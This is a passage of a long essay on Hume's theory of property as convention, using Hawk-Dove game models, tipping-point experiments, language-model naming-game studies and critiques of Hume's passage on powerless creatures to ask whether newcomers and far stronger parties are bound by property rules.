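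A rationalist would answer that any newcomer who can reason will see that theft is wrong. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume opposes philosophers who thought that right and wrong are the same for every rational being and bind even God. He replies that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that someone can know what virtue is without conforming their will to it. On his view, a clever newcomer with no experience of the local people has no reason yet to leave their goods alone.

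Lewis's definition of a convention also doesn't depend on how a regularity began, since all five of his conditions concern what people now do, expect and prefer. But these conditions describe people who already follow the rule and expect others to follow it. A newcomer would have to come to satisfy them too, and the definition doesn't show that this will happen.

### What a newcomer has to learn

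A newcomer must first recognise who the possessor is. Suppose he comes from a place where unfenced land is free to anyone, and he settles on an unfenced field that a local family regards as theirs. Each side thinks it was there first, so they fight. If his idea of possession agrees with the local one only half the time, he in effect fights or yields at random. He and the locals then each average 12.5 in their contests, instead of the 20 they would average if they agreed on who the possessor was. He would gain by learning the local signs of possession, but he has to realise that the fights happen because he is misreading those signs, not simply because his neighbours are aggressive.

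He must also expect possessors to resist, because an intruder expects to do better by yielding only if he thinks the chance of resistance is above two thirds. Suppose he starts out regarding every frequency of resistance as equally likely. After he has seen *n* possessors in a row resist, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will resist at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Before his first contest the estimate is one half, so fighting seems to be worth 15 and yielding 10, and he fights. After one contest it is two thirds, and he is indifferent. After two it is three quarters, so yielding seems to be worth 5 and fighting 2.5, and he yields.

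An ignorant newcomer therefore learns to yield after one or two fights, or after none if he can watch other people fight. But a traveller who starts equally ignorant and meets only one owner, once, will fight and never get to use what he learns. In Hume's account, restraint grows with experience, which gives little reason to expect it from someone who is only passing through.

### How many newcomers can a convention absorb?

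A newcomer adapts to the rule because most of the people he meets follow it. Hume noticed that this depends on newcomers arriving a few at a time. If a whole generation left at once and another took its place, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the new one could set up any government it liked. But among people, someone dies and someone else is born every hour, so each newcomer finds the old rule in force. Hume uses this to argue that the young ought to conform, since stability requires it, but it also helps explain why they do so.

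In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a group has to be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired the members of a group at random, and both partners typed a name for the same photograph of a face. Each gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they did not. Participants saw only their partner's answer and did not know the size of their group.

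Each group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then had confederates, whom the participants could not identify, enter a different name every time. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the real participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with a quarter or more, most participants switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the result.

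A new name can spread when only a quarter of people's partners use it, because some people will by chance meet it more often than that. In their *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues use a model in which each person gives the name they have met most often in their last 12 encounters. When a quarter of partners use the new name, about one person in seventy will have met it seven or more times in those 12, and will switch. Other people then meet the new name slightly more often, so more of them switch. When only 15 per cent of partners use it, the chance is about one in 1,500, and too few people switch for the name to spread. The model's tipping point is 24.2 per cent in large populations, and the model correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the participants' choices.

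The critical share varies, and Centola and colleagues warn against treating a quarter as a constant. In their model, the share rises to 40 per cent if people remember their last 100 encounters, and falls below 10 per cent if the new convention has twice the payoff of the old one.

Property differs from names because the two sides want different outcomes, but the running example gives a threshold here too. Suppose that a share *c* of the population are newcomers who follow the paradoxical rule and never change, and that nobody can tell them from the locals. A local intruder who challenges a possessor gets 40 against a newcomer, who gives way, and −10 against a local, who fights, for an average of −10 + 50*c*. Yielding averages 20*c*, so challenging is better once *c* is above one third. The locals then begin to challenge one another too, and when nearly all intruders fight, possessors do better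 to give way. So newcomers can overturn the rule even if the locals outnumber them by almost two to one.

For other values the threshold is 1 − V/C, so it falls as the disputed thing's value rises. Newcomers who fight both as possessors and as intruders have a harder task, because locals never gain by intruding on them. Local possessors stand firm until two thirds of intruders fight. If the locals can recognise newcomers, they can go on respecting one another's possessions however they treat the newcomers' possessions.

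The confederates also differed from most newcomers in not caring about losing money and never learning from it. Newcomers who mind the losses will adapt, so even large numbers of them need not overturn the convention. Every society replaces its entire population within about a century, yet many of its conventions survive. A convention is in danger when many people hold to a different rule at the same time and are willing to accept losses for it.

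### Conventions among language models

With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers can control exactly what each player remembers. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a version of the naming game in populations of agents, usually 24, that were all copies of the same model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2023 or 2024.

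In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, which the program reshuffled every time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. The instructions mentioned a partner but no wider group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the population. Every model's population still settled on a single letter, and all but Llama 2's did so in about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter.

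In one check, Ashery and colleagues filled each agent's memory with interactions in which everyone had used the same letter, so the agents inherited a convention they had not helped to form. With three of the four models, the population kept to it. With the fourth, Llama 3.1, agents choosing between Q and M kept an inherited M but abandoned an inherited Q almost at once.

An agent's first choice did not predict this. With no memory, Llama 3.1 picked M about half the time (5,079 of 10,000 trials), yet Llama 3.1 populations ended up with M in all 40 runs. The preference appeared only once agents had a few successes and failures to respond to. A group of newcomers can therefore share a leaning that testing one of them on arrival would not reveal.

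Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, and counted how many it took to overturn the convention:

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions, which may have made them easier to sway. Still, the range is far wider than in the human experiment. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to a quarter for both letters. The number of committed agents a convention can withstand seems to depend heavily on who the other members are and whether they already lean towards the alternative.

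### Do language models notice what people notice?

Copies of one model are likely to find the same things prominent, but a newcomer to human society has to share people's sense of what is prominent. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Its main results come from seven open-weight Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. It also tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on a smaller scale.

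Each group's score is the chance that two of its members, drawn at random, would give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1. When the task was to choose the same option as a partner, a mixed group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. For example, most people asked to coordinate on one of five times of the week chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. Giving the GPT-oss models more time to reason did not help. The larger one often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the list was in random order.

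Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to pick the option most unlike the others, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models then scored 2.86 and the people had scored 2.88, so each group coordinated about equally well among its own members. But a model that chose Ontario would usually have failed to match a person. Likewise, a newcomer could belong to a group with orderly rules of its own and still clash with the locals.

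The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. The standard instructions told them that their partner was another language model, so the task gave them no reason to guess what a person would say. When the instructions placed the model in Nottingham with a human partner from the same city, agreement among the models rose to the human level or above, and they chose Saturday night nearly every time. Their results on the Florida question did not improve. The models seem to contain a good deal of information about what people find prominent, but they don't always use it unless the instructions specify who their partner is.

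Aharon and colleagues also used a game that is closer to a dispute over property. Two players have squares on a board scattered with discs of different values, and each decides separately who should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Claiming the same disc is like a Hawk-Dove fight with C equal to 1.4 times V, although here both players also lose if each offers the disc to the other. Against the recorded choices of university students, the larger GPT-oss model averaged 28.5 points and the students averaged 32.0. The smaller model scored about the same as the larger one, but the students averaged only 18.8 against it. The larger model's results resembled those of a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player, which suggests that it can use nearness much as people do.

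None of these games gave a player possession of anything before the contest, so they do not show whether a language model would yield to a possessor. Models also differ in what they find prominent. In the multiple-choice games, Aharon and colleagues found considerably more agreement within one family of models than in a mixed group. In a separate test, they asked two models which of 65 missing hikers had been found near a prominent feature of the landscape, such as a road or a trail junction. GPT-5.5 counted 36 and Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 19.

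### Arriving after everything has an owner

A newcomer who has learnt the rule may still see nothing wrong in taking a stranger's goods. But on Hume's account, the founders saw nothing wrong in it at first either, since they followed the rule out of self-interest alone.

The more lasting difference is that a newcomer will find most things already owned. This will put him close to the position of the permanent intruder, who complies with the rule but has no reason to want it to survive. If he is the possessor in one contest out of ten, he gets an average of 4 under the rule, compared with 6.7 without it. He gains from the rule only if he is the possessor in more than one contest in six, though he may acquire enough property to reach that point through trade and wages.

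Even so, if he alone followed the paradoxical rule, he would average −7 instead of 4. A large enough group of such newcomers might change the rule, but each of them would suffer similar losses until it changed.

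## Does the rule hold a player who is far stronger?

A newcomer who is no stronger than the locals leaves their possessions alone because a possessor who resists is as likely to win as he is. Now suppose that the newcomer is the stronger side, and that the stronger side wins a fight with chance *x*. He wants something that a local possesses, and the local will resist. If he attacks, he gains V with chance *x* and loses C with chance 1 − *x*, so attacking is worth

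*x*V − (1 − *x*)C

on average, and walking away is worth 0. With V = 40 and C = 60, an equal who attacks loses 10 on average. Attacking breaks even when *x* is 0.6 and gains 30 when *x* is 0.9. At 0.9 the payoffs, with the newcomer's first, are:

| | Local fights | Local gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer fights** | 30, −50 | 40, 0 |
| **Newcomer gives way** | 0, 40 | 20, 20 |

The newcomer does better by fighting, whether the local resists or gives way. The local can see this and would lose 50 on average by resisting, so he gives way. This is the only equilibrium. If C is greater than V, the same result holds whenever *x* exceeds C/(V + C).

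Possession no longer matters between the newcomer and a local. The newcomer keeps what he has and takes what he wants, so he gets 40 from every contest instead of the average of 20 that the rule would give him. The locals can go on respecting one another's possessions because they are still equals, but the newcomer has no reason to follow the rule, even though everyone else does.

### How much stronger is far stronger?

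The newcomer holds back only if C is at least *x*/(1 − *x*) times V. That fraction is the odds of his winning, and it rises steeply as victory becomes more certain. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, suggest calculating one side's chance of winning by dividing its strength by the total strength of both. The odds then equal the ratio of the two strengths, so a newcomer nine times as strong as the owner holds back only if his loss from defeat would be at least nine times the value of the thing.

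| Newcomer's chance of winning | Ratio of strengths | C must be at least | Most valuable thing he leaves alone if C is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 × V | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 × V | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 × V | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99 × V | 0.6 |

So the rule doesn't disappear all at once. It stops protecting valuable things first and trifles last.

The table probably overstates how safe the owner is, because it keeps C at 60 however strong the newcomer is. A much stronger side usually also suffers less from a defeat. If the newcomer lost only 20 in a defeat, he would attack with any chance of winning above one third.

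However, the formula assumes that the winner of a fight suffers no losses. Hall and colleagues count losses for the winner as well as the loser, which matters a great deal when one side is almost sure to win. If the newcomer would lose more than V even in victory, he stays away even when *x* is 1. An owner who has no hope of winning may still wound the attacker, or burn the barn before the attacker reaches it. But this is ordinary deterrence, which would protect a thief's loot just as well and would work on a newcomer who had never heard of property.

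Owners can also fight together. Suppose, for illustration, that the strengths of people who fight side by side add up. Six locals would then reduce a newcomer's chance of winning to 0.6 if he were nine times as strong as each of them, and sixty-six would do the same if he were ninety-nine times as strong. But each local would rather leave the fighting to the others, so they are again in the position of Hume's rowers and need a second convention, of coming to each other's defence. If the newcomer holds back in this case, he does so because he is outnumbered and not because he follows a convention.

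### When the stronger side gives way

Maynard Smith and Parker found the same threshold in a model that leaves possession out. A large animal meets a small one, both know which is which, and the large one wins a fight with chance *x*. (They write D for C.) A strategy consists of a chance of fighting when larger and a chance of fighting when smaller. They prove that no strategy can last if it leaves either choice to chance, and they find three stable patterns:

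- **The larger fights and the smaller gives way.** This is stable if C/V is above (1 − *x*)/*x*, which is always true when C exceeds V. They call it the common-sense outcome.
- **Both fight.** This is stable if C/V is below (1 − *x*)/*x*, so the injury has to be minor.
- **The smaller fights and the larger gives way.** This is stable if C/V is above *x*/(1 − *x*). They call it paradoxical, as they do the rule that intruders win, although here the word refers to strength and not to possession.

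With C at 1.5 times V, the last pattern, in which the strong defer to the weak, is stable only while *x* is below 0.6. The Bourgeois rule requires this deference whenever a stronger intruder meets a weak possessor. That part of the rule is therefore stable only when it would also be stable for the strong to defer to the weak in general.

Odd as it seems, the strong can settle into deferring to the weak for the same reason that others defer to a possessor, which is that a large animal that started to fight would meet opponents who fight back. According to Maynard Smith and Parker, this requires that injury be severe, that the animals know which of them is larger, and that size be a poor guide to who would win. By definition, the last condition does not hold when one player is far stronger.

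Even below the threshold, they think the paradoxical outcome is unlikely in nature, because a population can reach the common-sense outcome from a wider range of starting points. When *x* = 0.55 in the running example, the stronger side does better to give way only if more than 80 per cent of weaker opponents fight, whereas the weaker side does better to give way once 57 per cent of stronger opponents fight. A population with no settled habits will therefore usually drift towards the weaker side giving way.

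Where the rule is already established, nearly all possessors resist, so a newcomer with a 0.55 chance of winning a fight does better to yield. The rule can therefore restrain someone slightly stronger, provided that it was in place before he arrived. Starting such a rule between unequal players would be harder than keeping one going.

### When the newcomer does not know his own strength

So far both sides have known *x*. Maynard Smith and Parker also analysed animals that have to guess. In their example there are two sizes, and an animal misjudges its size relative to its opponent's one time in three. If the larger animal always wins, fighting opponents that look smaller and giving way to those that look larger is still stable for any C between about a fifth of V and eighteen times V. There are more fights than before, because two animals of the same size can each take the other for the smaller.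 The reverse pattern is never stable when the larger animal always wins. It can be stable if the larger animal wins only two fights in three, but only when C is between 2.3 and 18 times V.

The newcomer's uncertainty about his own strength helps the owner. Because the value of an attack rises linearly with *x*, only the newcomer's average estimate of *x* matters. Suppose he thinks he would win either nine fights in ten or one in ten, but cannot tell which. In the running example, he attacks only if he thinks the chance that he would win nine in ten is above 62.5 per cent. A strong newcomer with no idea of his own strength puts that chance at 50 per cent, so he behaves like an equal and respects possession for the same reason equals do.

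This protection wears off with experience, as both sides learn how the contest would end, and they learn faster when it is more unequal. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest fought in rounds, like two rams butting, in which the prize is worth 10 and the harm from losing a round rises each time. If the stronger side wins every round, an animal does best to leave after one defeat. If it wins 80 per cent of rounds, animals leave after losing the third. Between equals, 72 per cent keep going until they have lost four.

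Hall and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated pairs of animals that meet repeatedly and can discover their relative strength only by fighting. The most successful strategies fought for a limited time and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. When the animals knew their relative strength from the start, sharing was stable only if fights were cheap and the two were closely matched. In most other cases, one animal dominated the other. The model has no owners or intruders, so it cannot show whether possession would have reduced this dominance.

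Wild sheep seem to settle rank mostly without fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker cite Geist's observations of Dall sheep, in which a strange ram that joins a group takes a rank partly according to the size of his horns. Only rams of about the same size fight over it. A big newcomer apparently does not have to start at the bottom, even though the residents were there first.

A weak owner might try to look stronger than he is, which would protect him until somebody tested him. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, bluffing spreads as long as rivals can't detect it. Maynard Smith and Parker expect animals to get better at detecting bluffs, though bluffing may survive where a mistake could lead to serious injury.

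### A victim who stops working

The Hawk-Dove game takes the disputed resource as given. But people make much of what they own, and they will make less if someone is going to take it. *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights* (Muthoo 2002) models this response. Two players live without any law. In each period they decide how much to work, see what the other has produced, and decide whether to fight for it. Each has a fixed chance of winning, and the winner takes everything the loser has produced, though some fights end with nothing changing hands. Nobody gets hurt, so a player who fights risks only his own output, and a strong player who produces little has almost nothing to lose. A player does better to fight if his chance of winning times the other's output is greater than the other's chance of winning times his own output.

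In an invented example, a farmer who expects to keep his whole crop grows 100 units. The effort is as bad for him as losing 50 units, so he is 50 better off. Each extra unit takes more effort than the one before, and he stops when the next unit isn't worth the effort, given his chance of keeping it. If a neighbour who grows nothing can rob him successfully half the time, the farmer grows 50 and the neighbour gets 25 on average. If the neighbour succeeds nine times in ten, the farmer grows 10 and the neighbour gets 9 on average. If he succeeds ninety-nine times in a hundred, the farmer grows only 1. Muthoo proves under fairly general conditions that beyond some point a robber becomes poorer as he becomes stronger.

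To stop each other from stealing, Muthoo's players threaten to return to their old behaviour for good after a single theft. The threat works if both gain from respecting each other's output and care enough about the future. Players of similar strength and skill both gain. The neighbour who grows nothing gets 0 from mutual respect and 9 from robbery, so the threat does not deter him. Muthoo concludes that the usual picture of life without property, as a prisoner's dilemma that everyone would like to escape, is true only of players who are fairly alike. Hume's claim that each person keeps more under the rule also holds only for such players.

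The farmer could also pay the neighbour not to rob him. When the neighbour robs him nine times in ten, the farmer gains only 0.5 from his work, and together they get 9.5, compared with 50 if the farmer could work in peace. Suppose that next year's income counts for nine tenths as much as this year's. The neighbour then needs about 17 a year to give up the chance to seize one full crop, and the farmer gains by paying anything less than 49.5. If they split the gain equally, the farmer hands over about 29 of his 100.

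Under this arrangement, the farmer keeps most of his harvest, but he is paying tribute. The neighbour refrains from taking more because the farmer could stop working. Convention plays a role only in setting the amount, since many amounts would work and each side has reason to stick to the one the other expects.

Muthoo also finds, more surprisingly, that property can become more secure when an already strong player gets stronger. The victim of an overwhelmingly strong robber produces almost nothing, so the robber has more to gain from a settlement. Property can become less secure when a weak player gets stronger, because theft becomes worthwhile for him too.

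This offers little comfort, because Muthoo's players can steal only finished output. They can't take land or tools, or force each other to work, a limitation he acknowledges. A newcomer who wants the field and can farm it himself loses nothing if the farmer stops working.

### Taking without a fight

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models the extreme case of superior strength, in which a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has at no cost. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom. In the terms used here, *x* is 1 and C is irrelevant. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants anything that a weaker person has.

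To find one, let the strongest person choose whatever he likes best, then let the second strongest choose from what is left, and so on down. Suppose three people want three houses, and the weakest lives in the best one. The strongest moves into it, the second strongest takes the better of the remaining two, and the former owner gets the last. Who lived where at the start makes no difference, because people's rank in strength determines what they can end up with. In an ordinary market model, their initial holdings determine this.

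Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such a division always exists and that, under standard assumptions, it is efficient, meaning that no one can gain unless someone else loses. The former owner could get his house back only at the expense of a stronger person. They intend this partly as a joke on their own profession, since economists use the same theorem to recommend markets. It is also a warning against judging a rule of property by its efficiency alone.

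The weak get something in this model only because the strong can't consume everything. Piccione and Rubinstein limit how much each person can use, and acknowledge that the strongest would otherwise get everything. They defend the limit as physically realistic for consumption, but accept that people's desire for wealth may be unlimited.

There is no violence in the jungle either. Rubinstein notes in his closing comments that people who know they are weaker can be persuaded to give up their goods without resisting. An observer could mistake this peace for the peace of the Bourgeois rule. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see a strong person want something that a weak person has, and then see who ends up with it.

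Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, a chapter based on the original article, stress that seniority at work and a persuasive manner can decide who gets what, as brute force can. These softer kinds of power depend on how other people respond to them, so a newcomer can ignore the local ranks, but the locals can't ignore his strength.

### Does trade protect the owner?

A strong newcomer may leave an owner alone because he wants to go on dealing with him. A simple formula illustrates when this is enough. Suppose that trade with the owner is worth *g* to the newcomer in every round, and that it ends for good if he takes the owner's property. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff in the next round is worth as a fraction of the same payoff now. All the future trade is then worth *g* + δ*g* + δ²*g* and so on, which adds up to *g*/(1 − δ). If the newcomer is certain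 to win, he does better to respect the owner's possession when

*g*/(1 − δ) ≥ V.

With V = 40 and δ = 0.9, the newcomer respects property only if trade is worth at least 4 a round. With δ = 0.99, trade has to be worth only 0.4, so a patient newcomer will tolerate a rather unprofitable partner. But if *g*, the value of trade per round, falls to 0.1, even the newcomer with δ = 0.99 respects no property worth more than 10. If *g* is zero, he respects no property at all, however patient he is.

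Here *g* is the newcomer's gain over his next best option, which may be much less than the total value of what the owner supplies. It shrinks if the newcomer finds another supplier or learns to do the work himself. The owner must also be free to refuse, because a newcomer who can force him to work gets both the work and the property.

Patience helps less than the formula suggests when the thing in dispute lasts. A field that yields 4 a round is worth 4/(1 − δ) to someone who seizes it, which is 40 when δ is 0.9 and 400 when it is 0.99. The discount factor then cancels out, and the condition is that trade must be worth at least as much per round as the field. Patience may even make matters worse. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) analyses a model of conflict over time in which waste grows with how much the players value the future and with how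 effective conflict is. In models of this kind, a victory can strengthen the winner in later rounds, and a patient player values that more.

*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) combines trade and force by adding bargaining to the jungle model. The stronger side can seize goods only up to a certain point, beyond which property is secure and the two sides have to agree. Taking as much as possible is rarely the final outcome, because both sides can usually gain by trading afterwards. The stronger side therefore threatens to take goods in order to get better terms. A weak owner may keep a trading partner but still lose much of what the trade is worth.

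None of this restraint depends on a convention of property. The newcomer would spare a useful partner and rob a useless one whether or not others respected possession.

### Other strong players

The remaining possibility is that the newcomer is not the only strong player. Among themselves the strong are equals, and each of them gains from a rule of respecting possession. Let R be what that rule is worth to a would-be taker, and *q* the chance that this particular taking destroys it. As a second illustration, he does better to leave the weak owner alone when

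*q*R > V.

The running example gives a rough estimate of R. Equals average 20 a contest under the rule and 6.7 without it, so the rule is worth about 13.3 a round to each of them. Over repeated rounds, that adds up to about 133 when δ is 0.9 and 1,333 when it is 0.99. To protect a thing worth 40, *q* must be above 30 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. If the strong have a long future together, even a small risk to their own rule might restrain them.

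The convention matters again here. R exists only because the strong follow the rule with one another, so the weak owner benefits from a convention between other people.

Whether he benefits depends on *q*, and the strong have a reason to keep it low. If they can tell who is weak, they can respect one another's possessions and take everybody else's. That rule is as stable as one that protects everyone, and each strong player does better under it, since he gets 20 on average from a contest with an equal and 40 from one with a weak owner. Taking from the weak is then no sign that a player will break the rule with his equals. *q* is higher if strength is hard to see, because nobody can then be sure which owners the rule leaves out. It is also higher if the strong hold claims on the weak, such as debts or shares in their businesses, because anyone who robs the weak then also takes from the strong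 players who hold those claims.

Another strong player might also defend the weak owner directly, perhaps to stop a rival from growing stronger. This is ordinary deterrence, because an attacker would face greater losses and a lower chance of success. It lasts as long as the protector has an interest in defending the owner.

Since *q* cannot be more than 1, the risk of the rule collapsing cannot protect the weak once V is greater than R. A strong player who considers one field at a time may decide that each is worth too little to risk the rule. But if he can take everything the weak own at once, V is the value of all of it, and he may gain even if the rule among the strong is certain to collapse.

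## Do the strong owe the powerless any respect for their property?

Someone who can take the property of the weak at no loss to himself has no self-interested reason to hold back. If self-interest is his only motive, he will take it, but whether he ought to is a separate question. Hume touches on both questions in two short paragraphs of the *Enquiry*, and his readers still disagree about what he meant.

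### Creatures that cannot resist

Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry*, imagines a species that lives among people and can reason, but is so much weaker in body and mind that it cannot resist them. These creatures can never make people "feel the effects of their resentment", however badly people treat them. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat the creatures gently, but justice would place no restraint on anyone. The creatures could have no rights or property. They would have to give up whatever people wanted from them, and "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

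Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks justice comes entirely from its usefulness to the public. As in the *Treatise*, he tests this by imagining circumstances in which justice would be of no use. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize anything that will save them, whoever owns it. A virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law, may arm himself with someone else's sword. In both cases, Hume holds that the obligation lapses along with the motive, because the obligation rested only on usefulness. The case of the weak creatures is similar, since ordinary people leave each other's goods alone because everyone suffers when they don't, but "no inconvenience ever results" from robbing someone who can't resist.

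In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, Sugden (2019) states that a rule is a convention in Hume's sense only if everyone prefers a society in which all follow it to one with no rule at all. People of equal strength meet this condition, but a far stronger newcomer does better without the rule, so he and the locals share no convention of property. For Hume, property depends on convention, so neither side has property rights against the other.

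The weak point in Hume's argument is the word "useless", since a rule against robbing the creatures would be extremely useful to them. Hume can call it useless only if they are not part of the public that justice serves, and he says they are not, because society "supposes a degree of equality". Later in the section he describes justice spreading from the family to a group of families, and then to separate societies that deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage". It spreads only as far as people have something to gain from each other.

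### Animals, Indians and women

Hume says that people plainly stand in this relation to animals, and he leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason.

Hume treats American Indians differently. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing with regard to them", and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that the Europeans were wrong, and that they did owe the Indians justice. Hume doesn't explain why, but he may have thought that the Indians could in fact resist, or that the two peoples had something to gain from each other. Sugden thinks Hume was uncomfortable with what his argument implied, and finds it difficult to know how Hume would have defended the claim that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane. By Hume's own account, the laws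 of humanity also gave the Indians little protection, since the Europeans ignored those too.

In many nations, Hume continues, men have reduced women to a similar slavery and made them incapable of owning anything. When men unite, they have enough bodily force in every country to maintain this "severe tyranny". But women are commonly able to break up the men's "confederacy" by their "insinuation, address, and charms", and so come to share in the rights of society. On this account, men's power depends on acting together, and women can weaken it by influencing individual men. A group that would lose every fight can therefore still come under the protection of justice if it can influence the strong in some other way, which Hume's imaginary creatures cannot do.

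### The charge of a fatal flaw

Many philosophers think the passage refutes Hume's own theory, and any other theory on which justice consists of rules that benefit everyone who follows them. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, names Thomas Reid, Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum among the critics. They object that one of the main purposes of justice is to protect weak people from strong ones, so great inequality makes justice more urgent. Buchanan asked whether people who contribute nothing could then be used for research on pain or bronzed to make lifelike statues. Some defenders of such theories accept part of the consequence. Sugden quotes David Gauthier, who conceded that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

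Barry also pointed out that human beings could themselves be the weak creatures if they met a species with advanced technology, as Zagorac (2015) reports in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. He argued that, on Hume's principles, justice would then lapse at once, even among human beings. The last step doesn't seem to follow, because people who can't resist the newcomers can still rob and injure one another. They still need rules of property among themselves, at least for whatever the newcomers let them keep. But nothing in Hume's theory would oblige the newcomers, as a matter of justice, to let them keep anything.

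These critics ask what the strong ought to do. They accept Hume's prediction that the strong will often take what they want, and they think this is why the weak need justice.

Cruise defends Hume by denying that strength is the relevant condition. Immediately after the passage, Hume imagines people so self-sufficient that they don't need each other, and says justice would have no place among them either. Cruise infers that justice applies only where people depend on one another, so it doesn't cover the weak creatures, who depend on us but give us nothing. He adds that physical strength would be an odd condition, since many animals are stronger than people.

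This reading fits the self-sufficient people well but the weak creatures less well. Hume describes the relation with the creatures as "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", but a slave-owner also benefits from his slaves and may depend on them for all his food. If dependence were enough, he would owe them justice. Hume says instead that they could hold property only with his permission, because they can't refuse him. On Cruise's reading, justice binds a strong newcomer who needs the locals' work. On the more literal reading, it binds him only if they can withhold that work.

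### The power to make resentment felt

The philosopher Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, also denies that Hume requires equal strength. She argues that by equality he means the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. This standard is easier to meet than equality in a fight, since an owner who is certain to lose may still be able to harm the attacker.

Baier thinks Hume added the condition because of women. The *Treatise* doesn't mention equality of power, but it has a chapter on the stricter rules of chastity that society imposes on women. Hume traces these rules to men's need to know which children are theirs. This raises the question of whether women were parties to the convention or men made it for them.

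She also reads the passage more mildly than the critics do. The creatures can obey, give up their goods and resent their position, so their relations with people are almost social. They have no part in making the conventions, but this alone wouldn't exclude them from the benefits, just as children have rights under laws they didn't make. On the most charitable reading, Hume means only that the creatures can't *depend* on the conventions of the strong to protect them. The strong might or might not include them, and the creatures could do nothing about it. On this reading, the passage is mostly about what the strong will do, and it leaves open whether they could make a rule that covers the weak. Hume's own wording is firmer, since he says that the restraints of property "would never have place" there.

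Cruise mentions a difficulty that goes back to Reid. To resent something is to feel that someone has wronged you, so resentment seems to presuppose justice and therefore cannot help explain it. Hume has an answer in the *Treatise*. Zagorac notes that Hume treats resentment there as a natural passion, a desire to see whoever injured us punished, so an injured person can want revenge before anyone has a rule about property. Zagorac also draws a hopeful conclusion from Baier, that a powerless group can press for a change in the conventions if it finds a way to make its resentment felt.

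### What humanity protects

Hume's defenders often point out that he gives the weak creatures some moral protection. In his theory, people have an obligation to do something when people would disapprove of someone for failing to do it. As Cruise explains, the disapproval must come from a "general point of view", which corrects for people's bias towards themselves and their friends. People who take this view would surely condemn cruelty to the powerless, so the strong ought to treat the powerless well, whether or not it is in their own interest.

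Sugden argues that obligations of humanity may be as strict as those of justice. Hume says that a father has a duty to look after his children, and that a rich man has a moral obligation to share what he doesn't need with people in want. Sugden assumes that people in Hume's time blamed a neglectful father as much as a man who didn't pay his debts. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law also required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children, using local taxes on property. Sugden says that for Hume, humanity and justice differ only in what causes people to feel obliged.

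Zagorac is less confident. She argues that Hume's humanity extends to everyone as a feeling, but people mostly act on it only for those close to them. Humanity also leaves the strong to decide how much to do and which interests of the weak to consider, and it doesn't require them to protect any that conflict with their own.

Even someone who sincerely wants to help may ignore what the weak want. In an example Zagorac takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge, the crew of an advanced spaceship find rational beings on a planet facing an ecological disaster. The inhabitants could live equally well on another planet but refuse to leave. The crew move them by force, convinced that this is for their own good.

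The example shows why humanity is a poor substitute for property even when the strong take it seriously. Property lets an owner keep a thing that someone else could use better, or that he would arguably be better off without, whereas humanity protects his welfare. A strong newcomer could take a farmer's land, feed and house him generously for the rest of his life, and still have treated him gently in Hume's sense. Similarly, the parish relief that Sugden mentions gave a pauper food and shelter but no land.

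### Aid to the powerless as a convention

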